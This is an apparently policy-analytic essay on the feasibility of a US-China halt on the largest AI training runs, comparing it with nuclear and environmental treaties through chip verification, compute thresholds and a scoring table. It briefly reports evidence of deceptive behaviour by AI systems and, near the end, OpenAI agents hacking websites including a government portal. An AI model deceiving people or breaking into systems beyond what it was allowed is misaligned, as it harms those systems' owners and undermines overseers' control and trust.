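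AI's physical infrastructure is fairly visible. Few companies can make the most advanced chips, and large data centres need land, cooling and a lot of electricity. Sastry and colleagues, whom Hatz discusses, argue for controlling hardware for these reasons, but they also note that chips are harder to find than uranium because they are not radioactive. Satellites can see a data centre but cannot show whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. This makes a data centre harder to monitor than a missile silo but easier than a vaccine plant.

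To close this gap, Baker suggested building mechanisms into the chips so that inspectors could check how their owners had used them. Inspectors would also have to confirm that nobody had tampered with the mechanisms or moved chips to a secret site. He estimated that inspections would cost about as much as those under the nuclear non-proliferation treaties, or less. But the technology still needed research in 2023, and he expected governments to be less willing to pay for verification of AI than of nuclear weapons.

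Rules about how states use AI are much harder to check. If software chooses hundreds of targets a day and a commander approves them, a rival cannot tell from outside whether a human made the decisions. The Shenzhen promise on military AI therefore has the same weakness as the Biological Weapons Convention.

### Substitutes and ordinary uses

Frontier AI does not yet have a substitute comparable to the chemicals that replaced CFCs. Existing models and narrower systems, such as those that design drugs, could provide many of the benefits of larger models. But they would not provide the advantage of having a better model than a rival, and fear of losing that advantage drives much of the race. The closest equivalent to a safe chemical would be a powerful model that its developers could reliably control. The UN panel found that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking,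 according to dpa-AFX.

A substitute could still appear, as one did for CFCs once DuPont expected limits on them. Rules that let developers train larger models only after proving they could control them might encourage safety research in the same way. But better algorithms can substitute for computing power, which would let a developer under a computing limit build the models the limit was supposed to prevent.

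Dangerous uses of AI are hard to separate from ordinary ones, because the same skill lets a model repair a flaw in a program or exploit it. Hatz reports that Hickey, drawing on the INF Treaty, argues that governments should make it easier to tell permitted systems from restricted ones before they try to verify limits. One rough dividing line is the size of the training run. Most businesses use models that others have trained, so they would never come near a limit on very large training runs. But the limit would stop useful models as well as dangerous ones, and some models below it could still be dangerous.

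### Agreement about the danger

In 2023 Afina and Lewis wrote that there was no hard scientific evidence that AI posed an existential risk. Many of the works in Hatz's review also stress that AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima to create a consensus. Three years later, Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, cited growing evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI systems and said that science could not guarantee they would not cause catastrophic harm. His statement goes further than anything governments had in 2023, but it does not establish what would cause a catastrophe.

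Governments agree more about particular risks, such as hacking and help with biological weapons, than about how much AI development to allow. Nobody knows how much computing makes a model dangerous, or whether any single amount could serve as a threshold. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, cooperation collapsed when players knew only that the threshold for catastrophe lay within a wide range. If AI resembles that game, general warnings of danger will not be enough to restrain governments that each gain by continuing development.

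### Payments and penalties

American companies design most of the leading AI chips, so the United States controls something other countries want. A group of states could supply chips only to countries that accepted safety rules, much as members of the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries outside it. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal, which Hatz describes, combines such restrictions with domestic regulation and a promise to share AI's benefits.

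Washington currently uses export controls to keep China behind rather than to win a mutual limit. China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied with the November rule and warned of countermeasures, according to Head Topics. Disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved after the summit, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The controls give China no reason to accept a limit if it expects to face them either way.

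The United States would be harder to pressure. Under a joint halt, China's main threat against it would be to resume its own training. A similar threat backed START and the test ban, and such a threat deters only a government that would rather both sides stop than both continue.

### A halt to the largest training runs

Suppose the United States and China agreed that nobody in either country may train a model using more than 10²⁷ operations, the calculations that chips perform. If each chip completes 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a company with 100,000 chips would need about 116 days to reach that limit. At 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the site would use 200 megawatts, which is hard to hide. Both governments would declare their large data centres, and inspectors would check the chips' records as Baker proposes.

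A developer could spread the work over ten sites with 10,000 chips each. Each site would use only 20 megawatts and attract less attention, so inspectors would have to add up records from many places. They would also have to work fast, because the chips would still be in place and a country that decided to cheat could finish a forbidden run in under four months. By comparison, the United States would need six to ten months to prepare even a basic nuclear test.

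The limit would weaken over time. If the computing needed for a given performance keeps halving every eight months, it will fall to an eighth in two years. A run of 1.25 × 10²⁶ operations would then produce a model as capable as those the original limit was meant to prevent, and 12,500 chips could complete it in the same 116 days. Baker suggests lowering such thresholds as efficiency improves. The members of the Montreal Protocol can tighten its schedules by a two-thirds vote, but in an agreement with only two parties, each could veto a change.

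Each country could also see the deal as unfair. A halt would preserve the American lead in existing models, as the test ban preserved the American lead in test data, and China might see it as another Baruch Plan. The United States would give up much of the advantage of having more chips. A limit set above every planned run would avoid these objections but change nothing. If the largest planned run was 5 × 10²⁶ operations, for example, everyone could comply with a limit of 10²⁷ without changing their plans. Anyone judging the halt would also have to exclude restraint that would have happened anyway, such as the run that OpenAI held back by itself in August.

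The table shows scores for this halt and four treaties. A score of 2 means a condition mostly held, 1 that it partly held and 0 that it mostly did not. To limit hindsight bias, each treaty's scores describe the situation when governments concluded it. All the scores are judgements, and a reasonable reader could change them by a point.

| Condition | AI halt, 2026 | Test ban, 1996 | START I, 1991 | Kyoto, 1997 | Montreal, 1987 |
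|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main powers want restraint | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Restraint costs them little | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Few states must agree | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Outsiders can observe conduct | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| A safer substitute exists | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Dangerous and ordinary uses separate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Payments or threats can work | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Governments agree on what would reduce the danger | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
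| Total | 5 | 12 | 15 | 4 | 10 |

The halt most resembles Kyoto, mainly because restraint is expensive and no good substitute exists. It resembles START only in the small number of states and, to a lesser extent, in the large physical sites that satellites can find. Those similarities explain why arms control appeals to people who design AI treaties. But START limited weapons that both governments could do without, while the United States and China are still competing to build more capable AI.

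The total score probably overstates how well AI meets these conditions. Two of its five points come from the small number of states, the condition with the weakest support in the historical cases, and AI scores zero on the cost of restraint, which has the strongest support. The halt is worse placed than Kyoto in one respect, because governments agreed by 1997 that emitting less would reduce the danger, and they have not agreed that halting AI would.

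The scores could change quickly. If both governments came to fear their own largest training runs, the scores for wanting restraint and for agreeing on the danger could each rise to 2, and the score for cost to 1, bringing the total to 10, the same as Montreal's. Vermeer thought a pause might become more feasible after an incident that made the public acutely aware of catastrophic risk. The incidents of 2026 have not been enough. OpenAI's agents had already hacked into several websites, including an Australian government portal, by the time Trump spoke in Shenzhen and rejected international regulation.
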